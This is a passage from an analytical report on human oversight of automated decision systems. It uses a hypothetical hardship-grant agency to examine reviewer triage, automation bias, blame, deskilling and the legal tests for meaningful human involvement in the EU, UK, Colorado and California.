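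The 13.6% and 89% figures don't apply to the question of how much the roofer's gambling should count. Building or testing an automated check requires examples labeled as dangerous or safe, and there are no agreed labels for errors in weighing factors. The study therefore gives an agency a reason to automate checks on facts, but not to expect that a second program would weigh the factors better than the first. Even for commands, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

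### Which cases to send

The agency has time for 4,000 proper reviews, so it has to choose which files to review. The obvious choice is the files where the software's confidence is lowest. Suppose the software has low confidence on 2,000 files and gets 500 of them wrong, medium confidence on 6,000 and gets 300 wrong, and high confidence on 12,000 and gets 200 wrong. Suppose officers catch 60% of errors in a 45-minute review and 30% in a nine-minute one, and override 3% of correct recommendations in either. If the agency sends officers all 2,000 low-confidence files and 2,000 of the medium-confidence ones, the choices compare as follows.

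| Files reviewed | Wrong recommendations among them | Mended | Spoiled | Net change in right decisions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All 20,000, nine minutes each | 1,000 | 300 | 570 | −270 |
| 4,000 at random, 45 minutes each | 200 | 120 | 114 | +6 |
| The 4,000 least certain, 45 minutes each | 600 | 360 | 102 | +258 |

The officers work the same number of hours in every row.

The advantage of reviewing the uncertain files depends on officers judging them as well as they judge the others, which is doubtful. Software is often unsure because the factors nearly balance, and then the officer may find the case just as hard, or it may have no right answer. If officers caught only 40% of the errors in these files and overrode 10% of the correct recommendations, they would fix 240 errors and introduce 340 new ones.

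*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports how people reacted when they could not check everything. Psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. Many started by going through every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistakes the AI tended to make, or to make sure that borderline students were graded fairly. These are the participants' impressions and do not show that the preferred methods caught more errors.

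If officers review only the cases where the software has low confidence, they miss its confident mistakes. Suppose a data supplier fails to update its records, so that 300 applicants like the roofer still appear to live with a partner who has left. The software finds a wage in each household and refuses each application with high confidence. No officer would see these files, although the landlord's letter would settle each of them in a minute. Confident mistakes often come from a wrong or missing fact, so they include many of the errors that officers are best at correcting.

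The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand over the cases it cannot handle. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on unless its designers built in a way to stop. Some failures produce no uncertainty to detect. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot did not detect a white truck crossing the road against a bright sky, so it could not alert the driver to the truck before the fatal crash.

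Ghanem expresses the general problem as a formula, in a paper about software security. Let b be the chance that the system makes a mistake on a given file and t the chance that the check misses it. The share of files with a mistake that gets past both is then

(average of b) × (average of t) + covariance of b and t

In the table, b averages 5%, and 80% of files never reach an officer. If the agency picks files for review at random, b and t are unrelated, the covariance is zero, and 5% × 80% = 4% of files, or 800, contain an error that no officer sees. Selection by confidence lowers the covariance to −2% and the number of unseen errors to 400. But the covariance rises with every kind of mistake that the software makes with high confidence, as with the 300 outdated households. According to Ghanem, this happens because a model assigns a low probability of error to the cases it habitually gets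 wrong, and therefore tends not to flag them.

The agency therefore needs other reasons for sending a file to an officer. One is high stakes. Overriding a wrong refusal matters more when the applicant would otherwise be evicted next week, even if officers, like the junior clinicians in the earlier study, catch no more errors when the stakes are higher.

Unusual files deserve attention because the software has seen few like them and they may contain a rare fact that it doesn't consider but that should change the decision. The agency can find some of these files without relying on the software's confidence. The EDPS gives as examples income records that conflict with what the applicant declared, and hardship that no document records. A letter that fits none of the software's fields could also prompt a review. But officers have seen few such files either, so they need time to make enquiries.

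A random sample finds the fewest errors per hour of review, but it is probably the part of the workload to defend hardest. If officers reviewed 400 random files from the 12,000 about which the software is very sure, they could expect to find about 7 errors. The 300 households with outdated information would add about 10 more, and two or three landlords' letters describing the same problem would be enough to start an investigation. An agency might divide its 4,000 reviews into 2,000 uncertain files, 1,000 refusals with an eviction date, 600 unusual files and 400 random ones. The exact split matters less than protecting the random reviews, because a manager who looks only at errors found per hour will want to cut them.

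The other 16,000 decisions would then go out without human review. Whether or not the law permits that, the agency should at least not put an officer's signature on them.

### What the officer sees, and in what order

The officer needs evidence that did not pass through the software, such as the original documents or a phone call. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims routed to them for denial lacked even basic information about the patient. A machine-written summary of the file saves time, but if the program that recommends refusal also writes the summary, a fact missing from its analysis will probably be missing from the summary too. Explanations of the model are also a poor substitute for the evidence, since they mostly describe how the model used the facts it had.

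If officers cannot read everything, the agency can decide what they read first. It could start them with the documents that arrived most recently, or with those the software did not use, and show the score only afterwards. A summary can safely help officers find documents, for instance by listing each one with its date and sender, as long as they read the ones that matter.

Ghanem notes that a reviewer who reads the system's recommendation before forming a view is no longer independent of it. This is the main argument for having officers record their own view first. In experiments, doing so has not made physicians more accurate, and it takes time, so an agency with nine minutes per file has little reason to require it for every file. The agency can require it in the random sample, where officers would write down the decisive facts and a provisional answer before seeing the recommendation.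 This would give the agency a record of the views officers abandon after seeing the recommendation.

### Who may override, and at what cost

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally override the category, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. It also reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared questions from their superiors.

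An agency can have the same effect without prohibiting anything. Suppose an officer can agree with one click, but overriding requires filling in a form and finding a supervisor, which takes 20 minutes. If the officer has nine minutes per file, each override uses the time allotted to more than two other applicants. A conscientious officer might reasonably decide that a probable mistake isn't worth correcting.

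Supervisors' sign-off can still help when officers override too often, because the earlier calculation showed that these officers can do better with a stricter threshold. Its effect depends on what the supervisor asks. Asking which document supports an override removes overrides that have no evidence behind them, while asking whether the officer is sure about going against the system mostly removes overrides by nervous officers. The agency could also make accepting a recommendation take more effort by asking officers, in a sample of the cases where they accept it, to name the document that supports it.

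Performance targets can discourage careful review even when reviewers have the time, information and authority to do it. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard that showed how fast they had cleared PXDX cases. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and issued debt notices when they differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because internal targets rewarded the number of notices issued over their accuracy. Faas and colleagues list four conditions that earlier researchers set for effective oversight: the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over one's own actions, and the right intentions. Robodebt's staff had the power to intervene and understood the system, but their targets gave them no incentive to check the notices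 carefully.

An agency needs to know how much work its officers do. It could count files per team rather than per person, and report the count next to the share of seeded errors caught, so that nobody can improve one at the expense of the other without it showing.

### Blame for departing from the software

Reviewers also consider what will happen to them if they are wrong. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, Axios, 23 November 2026) describes simulated malpractice trials that researchers published in *NEJM AI*. Mock jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time when a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged, and 78.7% of the time when the radiologist missed a lung cancer that the AI had flagged. In both cases, jurors sided with the patient more often than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Fewer ruled against the doctor after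 seeing data on the AI's error rate.

Jurors have some reason to react like this, because a doctor who was warned has less excuse for missing something. But they judge with hindsight, and because only patients who came to harm sue, jurors never hear about the many times a radiologist rightly dismissed a false alarm. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, worries that doctors will protect themselves by ordering unnecessary scans.

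Unequal blame distorts decisions. Suppose the hardship officer thinks a recommendation is wrong with probability p, and considers wrongly overriding the software as bad as wrongly following it. The officer should override when p is above 50%. But if a wrong override brings three times as much blame as wrongly following the software, an officer who wants to avoid blame will override only when p > 3(1 − p), or above 75%. When p is between 50% and 75%, the officer will sign decisions they believe are probably wrong.

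The agency could promise not to discipline anyone for a documented override made in good faith, and investigate wrongly accepted recommendations as seriously as wrong overrides. It could also publish the software's error rate, which seems to have helped the doctors. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association called in November for laws to shield physicians from liability when AI products injure patients, and to hold institutions responsible for harmful errors by tools they require. The association represents doctors and so has an interest in this position, but the party that chooses the software can test it, which an individual doctor usually cannot do.

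A person placed in the loop can become what the anthropologist M. C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". As Naito summarises the argument, the person absorbs responsibility for a system without having meaningful control over it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, whom Bettelheim quotes, see this in medicine, where people assume that the operator controls the technology and so consistently hold physicians more liable than the AI's vendor, the hospital that bought it or the regulator.

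Sometimes the person is also at fault. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. But US accident investigators also faulted Uber's system for doing too little to ensure the driver was paying attention. Elish has argued that people are bad at taking over at the last minute in an emergency, so a design that depends on them doing so will fail even when drivers are trying.

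A hardship officer with nine minutes per file signs 10,000 decisions a year. If the software is wrong in 5% of them and the officer catches 40% of the errors, the officer still signs 300 wrong decisions. A few may be the officer's fault, but the agency could have predicted from its own staffing figures that anyone in the job would sign most of them.

### How reviewers lose their skill

Reviewing can also make people worse at reviewing. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described two "ironies of automation", among others: operators are asked to check a system that was installed because it does the job better than they do, and they lose their skill when the system does the work, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same is now happening to people who oversee AI agents, though theirs is a position paper and some of the evidence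 it cites is preliminary. The hardship agency illustrates how this could happen. Its older officers learned to judge a landlord's letter by deciding thousands of cases themselves, and a new officer who has only reviewed recommendations may never learn to do so.

Sending officers only difficult files could make this worse, because they would lose their sense of what an ordinary case looks like. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people out of oversight before their attention fades, training them to recognise fatigue, and giving them work that preserves their skills.

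The agency could set aside 5% of its officers' time for deciding files without a recommendation. For two officers that comes to 150 hours, or 200 files at 45 minutes each. As a result, 200 other files would go unreviewed, but these decisions can also serve as the blind second opinions the agency needs anyway to measure how much the software influences its officers.

### Warning signs

An agency can detect most of these problems from records it already has or could easily keep.

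| Warning sign | Indicator |
|---|---|
| The work does not fit the hours | Cases × minutes for a proper review ÷ reviewer minutes is above 1 |
| Officers sign without reading | Share of decisions signed before the officer opened any document |
| Attention fades during the day | Catch rate for seeded errors in the first and last hours of a shift |
| Confident mistakes get through | Error rate in a random sample of files about which the software was very sure |
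| Officers give up sound views | Share of correct first views that officers changed after seeing the recommendation |
| Overriding costs too much | Extra minutes an override takes, and overrides that officers start but abandon |
| Officers fear blame | Investigations of wrong overrides compared with investigations of wrongly accepted recommendations |
| Speed has displaced accuracy | Files per hour rise while the catch rate falls |
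| Officers are losing their skill | Accuracy on facts in files decided without the software, compared from year to year |

Some of these indicators stop working once officers know that managers use them. An officer who has heard that quick signatures look bad can leave a bank statement open for a while without reading it. Seeded errors are harder to game, because the officer has to find the mistake. The first indicator does not depend on officers' cooperation, and the agency can calculate it before hiring anyone.

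## Meeting the legal tests of meaningful human involvement

Many laws require a person to take part in automated decisions, whether or not that person makes the decisions better. Green surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms. Twenty, all laws or bills, restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and only seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

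One of the fourteen documents about discretion is a Canadian directive that requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency's automated system could have a high impact. Ten others concern American risk scores for courts and child welfare. In one of these, *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial risk score when sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular because a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, which is the influence the court was worried about.

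None of the seven policies that ask for meaningful involvement defines it precisely, but Green identifies three components in them. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree with the software, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information rather than rely on its output. Since Green's survey, European judges have ruled on particular reviews, and lawmakers in Britain, Colorado and California have written new tests.

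### An officer who approves 99%

Suppose an officer at the hardship agency signs 10,000 decisions a year, accepts 99% of the recommendations, and spends two minutes on each file. In two minutes, the officer can read about 480 words, which is perhaps enough to cover the application form.

The 99% acceptance rate proves little by itself, because it doesn't show whether the officer's 100 overrides were right or how many errors the officer missed. In the earlier signal detection example, the officer with the best possible threshold accepted 98.8% of recommendations even when 5% of them were wrong.

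The two-minute review time is stronger evidence against the officer, who would have to open the landlord's letter to learn that the roofer's partner has moved out. But some legal tests give more weight to the approval rate than to review time.

### The GDPR and the meaning of "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The conditions are stricter for health data, which an agency can hardly avoid using if it has to consider illness.

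Read literally, the article doesn't cover the officer's decisions, because a person signed each one. Green warns that this gives institutions a reason to add a superficial human step. European regulators' joint working party said in 2018 that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to somebody with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants would have little protection, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain the score.

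The hardship agency both runs the software and signs the decision, but the ruling still suggests that a court would examine how far the result depends on the score, not just who signed it. The officer's 99% agreement doesn't establish how far it depends on the score, but blind second decisions on the same files would help the agency find out.

Uber had shut drivers out of its app for alleged fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement was little more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had, and the drivers had no chance to give the reviewers their side.

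The hardship officer could face the same questions. If the agency's only evidence were 10,000 signatures and an average review time of two minutes, it would probably struggle to show that the review was real. Its decisions could still be lawful if a law authorised automated decisions and protected applicants. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed, so an agency should check which wording is in force.

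### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI systems, places part of the duty on whoever builds the software. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons". High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits, so the hardship software would probably count. The design must let the reviewer understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and "disregard, override or reverse" it. It must also let the reviewer stay aware of automation bias, which the article names.

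These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act shortly before then. According to the National Law Review, the amending law is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that it postpones most of the duties in Chapter III, which contains Article 14. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. A grace period may give some older systems longer.

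The hardship software could satisfy Article 14 even if the officer's review is poor, because the article mainly concerns what the design allows the officer to do. If the screen has an override button, shows the software's known weaknesses and warns about over-reliance, the developer has probably done most of what the article requires. The agency has a separate duty under Article 26 to choose reviewers with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An applicant could argue that two minutes per file does not amount to the necessary support, though Article 26 sets no minimum review time.

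Article 15 of the Act requires developers to declare how accurate a high-risk system is, but no article requires them or the agency to declare how many of its errors the reviewers catch. A judge might read "effectively" as requiring such evidence, but the word could equally mean that the reviewer has effective means of control.

### Britain's new definition

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which uses personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Hardship scoring is profiling, so it is hard to argue that an officer who adds almost nothing to the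 score is meaningfully involved.

A finding that nobody was meaningfully involved now matters less for many decisions. The new articles, in force since 5 February 2026, generally permit solely automated decisions if the institution provides safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the result. Decisions that use health data remain restricted, however, so the hardship agency still has a strong reason to show that its officers are meaningfully involved. The government can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

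According to Green, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, said in its 2020 guidance that a decision doesn't escape the rules "just because a human has 'rubber-stamped' it", and that reviewers should weigh the recommendation alongside all the other available information. Article 22A has since put the guidance's central idea into the statute.

Green also reports that both the ICO and the European working party warned that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the software too often. This warning is risky because managers who worry about looking too compliant might tell officers to override the software more often without giving them better evidence. The officers would then look more independent but could make worse decisions, as in the signal detection example.

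### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and public benefits. It is doubtful whether the law covers government agencies, because the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) imposes its duties on a "person doing business in Colorado". Its tests are still worth applying to the hardship officer because they are more detailed than the European ones.

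The Act applies when software "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The state's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that make it harder for an employer to argue that its software only advises and a recruiter decides. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes Rule 6.2, under which an output such as a score or ranking is "presumed to Materially Influence" a hiring decision if the employer reviewed it before or while deciding.

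The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. According to Staney, Rule 6.3 lists an independent review of "substantial information, other than the ADMT [automated decision-making technology] output," "the time reasonably necessary" to do it, authority, and expertise in the subject. The rules give the example of a manager who reads work samples and interviews every candidate but also sees their scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review, while a manager who simply hires the top name on a ranked list cannot.

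An officer who spends two minutes on a file would probably fall short on time spent and independent review, despite having the authority to disagree. But a past decision "not consistent with the ADMT output" also counts in the employer's favour. The wording doesn't require that decision to be correct, so the officer's 100 overrides might help the employer even if all of them were mistakes.

If the employer fails to rebut the presumption, the only result is that the Act applies to the software. The employer must then give notice that it uses the software and, within 30 days of a rejection, explain what part the software played. A rejected person can ask to have wrong data corrected, but this right does not cover "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". That limit roughly matches the distinction between checkable errors and weighing errors. Under such a law, the roofer could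 insist that the agency correct the household record but not that it give the gambling less weight.

The rejected person can also ask for "meaningful human review", which the Act does define. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the output, understand the main factors behind it, and consider "relevant, available primary evidence", and must not "default to the system output". Staney reports that the employer has 10 days to confirm a request and 45 days to finish the review, in which AI "may not assist". The landlord's letter would count as primary evidence, so an officer who never opened it would fail this test too.

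The Act requires such a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and only for people who ask. Suppose the hardship agency refused 10,000 people a year, 500 of them wrongly, and 5% of all those refused asked for a review, the same share of patients Cigna expected to appeal. At 45 minutes each, the resulting 500 reviews would take 375 hours a year, which even two officers could manage. But if wrongly refused applicants were no more likely to ask than others, only 25 of the 500 would get a proper review.

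While the presumption was still a draft, Crenshaw's (2026) *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, urged the state to narrow it to the statutory standard and give companies at least a year to comply. The Chamber's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* asked for objective signs of meaningful involvement, such as authority to review relevant information and reject a recommendation. Clear signs would help honest employers, but the 99% officer already has the authority in those examples and hardly uses it.

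These rules may go untested for some time. Staney describes them as adopted but not yet final. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, companies have 60 days to correct violations, and a court has suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Crenshaw also quotes the state's assurance that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations".

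### Corroboration in California

California has two separate tests. One is in its privacy regulations, which also start on 1 January 2027 and apply to larger businesses whose software makes significant decisions without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A company could therefore avoid these duties by using a reviewer who meets this test, whereas in Colorado a reviewer who sees the score triggers the presumption. An officer who reads only the screen would fail the California test if the file contained a relevant letter, but the test does not mention review time.

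The governor signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, it forbids employers to "rely solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss workers (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). If an employer "primarily relies" on one, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate it, or finds the output "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer may not use the output.

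The weak point is that a reviewer may corroborate a decision with "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS [automated decision system] output" instead of witness interviews, personnel files or the employee's work. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) describes delivery drivers who were penalised by their vans' cameras when other cars cut in front of them. A reviewer who watched the footage would see what had happened, but one who only checked the log would find an unsafe event recorded and might consider the decision corroborated.

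Suppose a manager approves 99% of a system's proposed dismissals, spending two minutes on each. The statute doesn't require a minimum review time or any particular training. If each log matched its proposal, the manager could argue that every dismissal was corroborated. An earlier version of the statute would have made this argument harder. The committee's June analysis of that version describes a duty to conduct "an independent investigation".

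The law shifts some of the burden of proof to employers. Once someone shows that the employer used such a system to make the decision, the employer must show either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it complied with the rules. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that a person corroborated the output. But the penalty is only $500 per violation, and the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages.

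### What the tests examine

The table compares what each test examines, including the official guidance and court rulings where they add something.

| Test | Authority | Competence | Time | Information | Influence of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Yes | Not named | All relevant data | Whether the decision "draws strongly" on it |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Yes | At most as "support" | The system's limits and how to read its output | Awareness of over-reliance |
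| UK, Article 22A | Yes | Yes | Not named | All available information | Extent of profiling |
| Colorado, rebutting the presumption | Yes | Yes | Yes | Substantial information besides the output | Presumed once seen |
| Colorado, review on request | Yes | Training | Deadline only | Primary evidence | Reviewer must not default to it |
| California privacy regulations | Yes | Yes | Not named | Output and other relevant information | Not tested separately |
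| California, SB 947 | Reviewer can block use of the output | Not named | Not named | May be the system's own data | Whether the employer "primarily relies" on it |

None of these laws requires an agency to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch, and only Colorado's rules on the presumption address whether the reviewer had enough time for the original decision. An agency subject to several of these tests could use Colorado's list to guide its records. For each decision, it would note which documents the officer opened, how long the review took, what the officer relied on besides the recommendation, and what qualified the officer to judge the recommendation.

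An agency can still measure the catch rate voluntarily. If a court doubted the reviewers' competence, as the Amsterdam judges did with Uber's staff, results from seeded errors would be better evidence than a training certificate. But they could also damage the agency's case. If the test showed that officers caught only 10% of the errors, an applicant's lawyer would want to see it. An agency that expects a bad result may therefore prefer not to test, and a legal duty to test would remove that option.

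### Why lawmakers test the procedure

Lawmakers want human control as well as accuracy. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 947, told the committee that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around". The committee's own analysis focuses more on mistakes, and warns that such systems can learn from biased data, draw inscrutable conclusions and miss the complexity of human behaviour. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) presents the law as a way to prevent abuses. If the main worry is that nobody is in charge of the system, it makes sense to require a person with the power to reject its decisions.

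Lawmakers also have to use the same wording for very different decisions. Colorado's legislature declared that the explanation a rejected person receives may need to vary by field, and left the details to the attorney general. Green accepts that an open standard can be appropriate when its application depends on context, but adds that at least some parts of it must improve outcomes.

A procedural test also works when nobody can say what the right answer was. Seeded errors can't test how well an officer weighs the roofer's gambling, but a judge can establish, without taking a view on gambling, whether the officer read the letter. English courts reviewing official discretion mostly limit themselves to questions of that kind, for similar reasons. The roofer also has a claim to be heard in this particular case. Knowing that the officer catches 80% of errors would be little comfort if the letter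 about the partner was in the other 20%.

Political bargaining probably also favours light procedures. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) recounts that California's governor vetoed McNerney's previous bill in 2025, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that use even innocuous tools. The version that passed dropped the duty to warn workers in advance. A duty to test reviewers with seeded errors in every personnel office would have been harder to ask for.

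### The objection that a signature is enough

The main objection is that institutions will follow the review procedure without anyone exercising judgement. SmarterArticles quotes Ben Wagner's term for this, "quasi-automation", in which people serve as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism" in an otherwise automatic process. It also argues that SB 947 comes close to what Amazon already said it was doing in 2019. A lawyer for the company had written that its system generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon replied that supervisors could override the system, but that doesn't show how often they did so or on what evidence.

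This criticism applies more to some laws than to others. Colorado's list would show that the officer's two-minute review was inadequate, and the Amsterdam judges rejected a review that a lower court had accepted. The criticism applies most to SB 947, because a reviewer can comply by comparing a system's conclusion with the system's own data.

Even an agency that does everything on Colorado's list may catch few errors. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had the expertise, the evidence and the freedom to disagree, but still did badly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Green makes the same point about American judges, who have full authority to override risk scores and often use it badly. Authority, training and evidence may all be necessary for a good review, but a court that finds all three still doesn't know whether the review corrects errors.

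Formal sign-off can also shift blame onto the reviewers. Green describes how Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a faulty facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that facial recognition had not failed, although the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives should have checked the match, but the chief and the system's suppliers had chosen to rely on such checks. Green instead proposes institutional oversight, which would require an agency to justify relying on human checks before it uses the system.

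Lawmakers could narrow the gap without giving up procedural tests. For errors of fact and misapplied rules, where a right answer exists, they could require institutions to plant errors in the cases officers review and disclose both the catch rate and the false override rate. Measuring only the catch rate would reward officers who override everything. To assess how officers weigh the considerations in a case, lawmakers would still have to rely on tests of time, authority and evidence. The two-minute officer would then have to show how many outdated household records they had caught, instead of pointing to 100 overrides of unknown quality.

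## Choosing another safeguard where case-by-case review fails

An agency that plants errors in its files may find that its officers catch only 10% of the errors, or that most of their overrides are wrong. It then has to fix the review, replace it, or stop using the software. Green argues that governments should make this choice before they adopt a system, and that laws requiring human review have let them put it off.

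### Green's argument, step by step

Green cites evidence that people often make decisions worse when they override algorithms, and concludes that they cannot do the checking that policies assign to them. Requiring human review still reassures legislators and the public, who then accept faulty systems they might otherwise have rejected. When such a system causes harm, the officials who chose it can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake. Green therefore proposes institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would have to justify the system with evidence and win public approval before using it.

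The claim about people's abilities is too general. Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overruled, but Allegheny County's call screeners probably corrected many scores that were too low, because they had heard the call. Green accepts that better design might improve review and calls this an open empirical question. Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation seemed promising in 2022, but it has since failed to help physicians in two trials.

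Green also cites Bainbridge's point that it is ironic to ask staff to check software that outperforms them, and adds that judging a prediction is harder than making one. This argument is persuasive when officers and software work from the same data, but not when an officer has read a letter that the software never received.

It is harder to show that review makes faulty systems acceptable. Green's examples include the Austrian employment service, which praised its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics pointed out its limits. Martin and Waldman, whom Crootof and colleagues cite, found that people considered legal decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved. Adding a person may therefore make a system look better whether or not the person improves anything. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*,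 compare this to greenwashing and advise readers to ask for evidence that the person has any effect. None of this shows what governments would have done if they could not promise human review. Some might have rejected the system and others automated the decision completely.

The evidence that blame shifts to front-line staff is stronger. Crootof and colleagues describe a 2017 collision between the destroyer USS *John McCain* and another ship that killed ten sailors. The captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards, and the notice showing which station was steering was too small for the helmsmen to spot. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to install a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

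Institutions evidently blame the nearest person even when no review policy put that person there, but a policy that calls the reviewer a safeguard makes blaming them easier. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, objects that reviewers get responsibility without power, and *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns against scapegoating them for failures they often can't control. Green would still hold staff partly accountable, depending on whether it was reasonable to expect them to do the job.

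### What the agency would have to justify

Green would first ask whether a use is unacceptable however well the system works. Critics of police facial recognition, for example, object to the surveillance itself, so an officer who corrected every false match would not satisfy them. For other uses, Green would ask how much discretion the decision needs and whether the system is trustworthy, given what is at stake and how it performs in rigorous, transparent tests. Trustworthy software could make most decisions that need little discretion. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the software is untrustworthy. If only one of the two conditions favours software, people should still decide, and should use the software only if research shows that it helps them.

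That research would begin with members of the public in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap. It would then continue with the officials who would use the system, and the agency would publish its case afterward. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires this for surveillance technology. A city department must describe the proposed uses and effects in a public report, which the city council discusses at an open meeting before deciding.

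Hardship grants need a lot of discretion, so under Green's test people would decide them unless trials showed that the software helped. But people are not necessarily safer. Individual asylum judges in San Francisco granted between 5% and 97% of their cases, and the hypothetical hardship officers disagree on a fifth of their files. An agency that rejects software should have to produce evidence about its officers too.

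The public can reject a good tool or approve a harmful one. Huq recounts in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes. The city gave it up in 2018 under community pressure, and the people who then chose the pipes had a far lower success rate. A council might equally approve hardship software that wrongs a few hundred poor applicants, who have few votes. Green criticises policies on human review for being untested, but cites no trial of institutional oversight either. Even so, an agency can fix a fault more cheaply before 20,000 people apply than afterwards, and it can publish its tests without waiting for a law.

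### Reasons to keep a person in the decision

Crootof and colleagues list reasons besides accuracy for including a person in an automated decision, such as slowing the system down, as the cost of a doctor's review once did at Cigna. Each purpose requires something different. A person who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while a person who explains decisions must understand the software but doesn't need the power to overrule it. Someone included only to take the blame needs neither, though Crootof and colleagues suspect that few designers would admit to that purpose.

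People also claim one purpose for human review when they have another. A profession may defend its members' jobs by saying that they catch errors, and then nobody asks whether better software would catch more. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state the purpose openly and regulate the whole system to suit it, as US railway regulators do. Designers of automatic train controls must give the driver timely feedback about what the automation did and why, and put urgent information in the centre of the display. Companies must also document their assumptions about human performance so that they can compare them with experience. The hardship agency could likewise write down the catch rate it expects and compare it with the actual rate a year later.

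Even if the purpose of review is not accuracy, an officer who spends nine minutes on the roofer's file, never speaks to the roofer and cannot explain the score gives the roofer neither a hearing nor a reason for the decision.

*Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) defends human judgement on the ground of individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide this. Error rates can't refute the argument, because an officer who is less accurate than the software might still give the person being assessed individual justice, which the software cannot.

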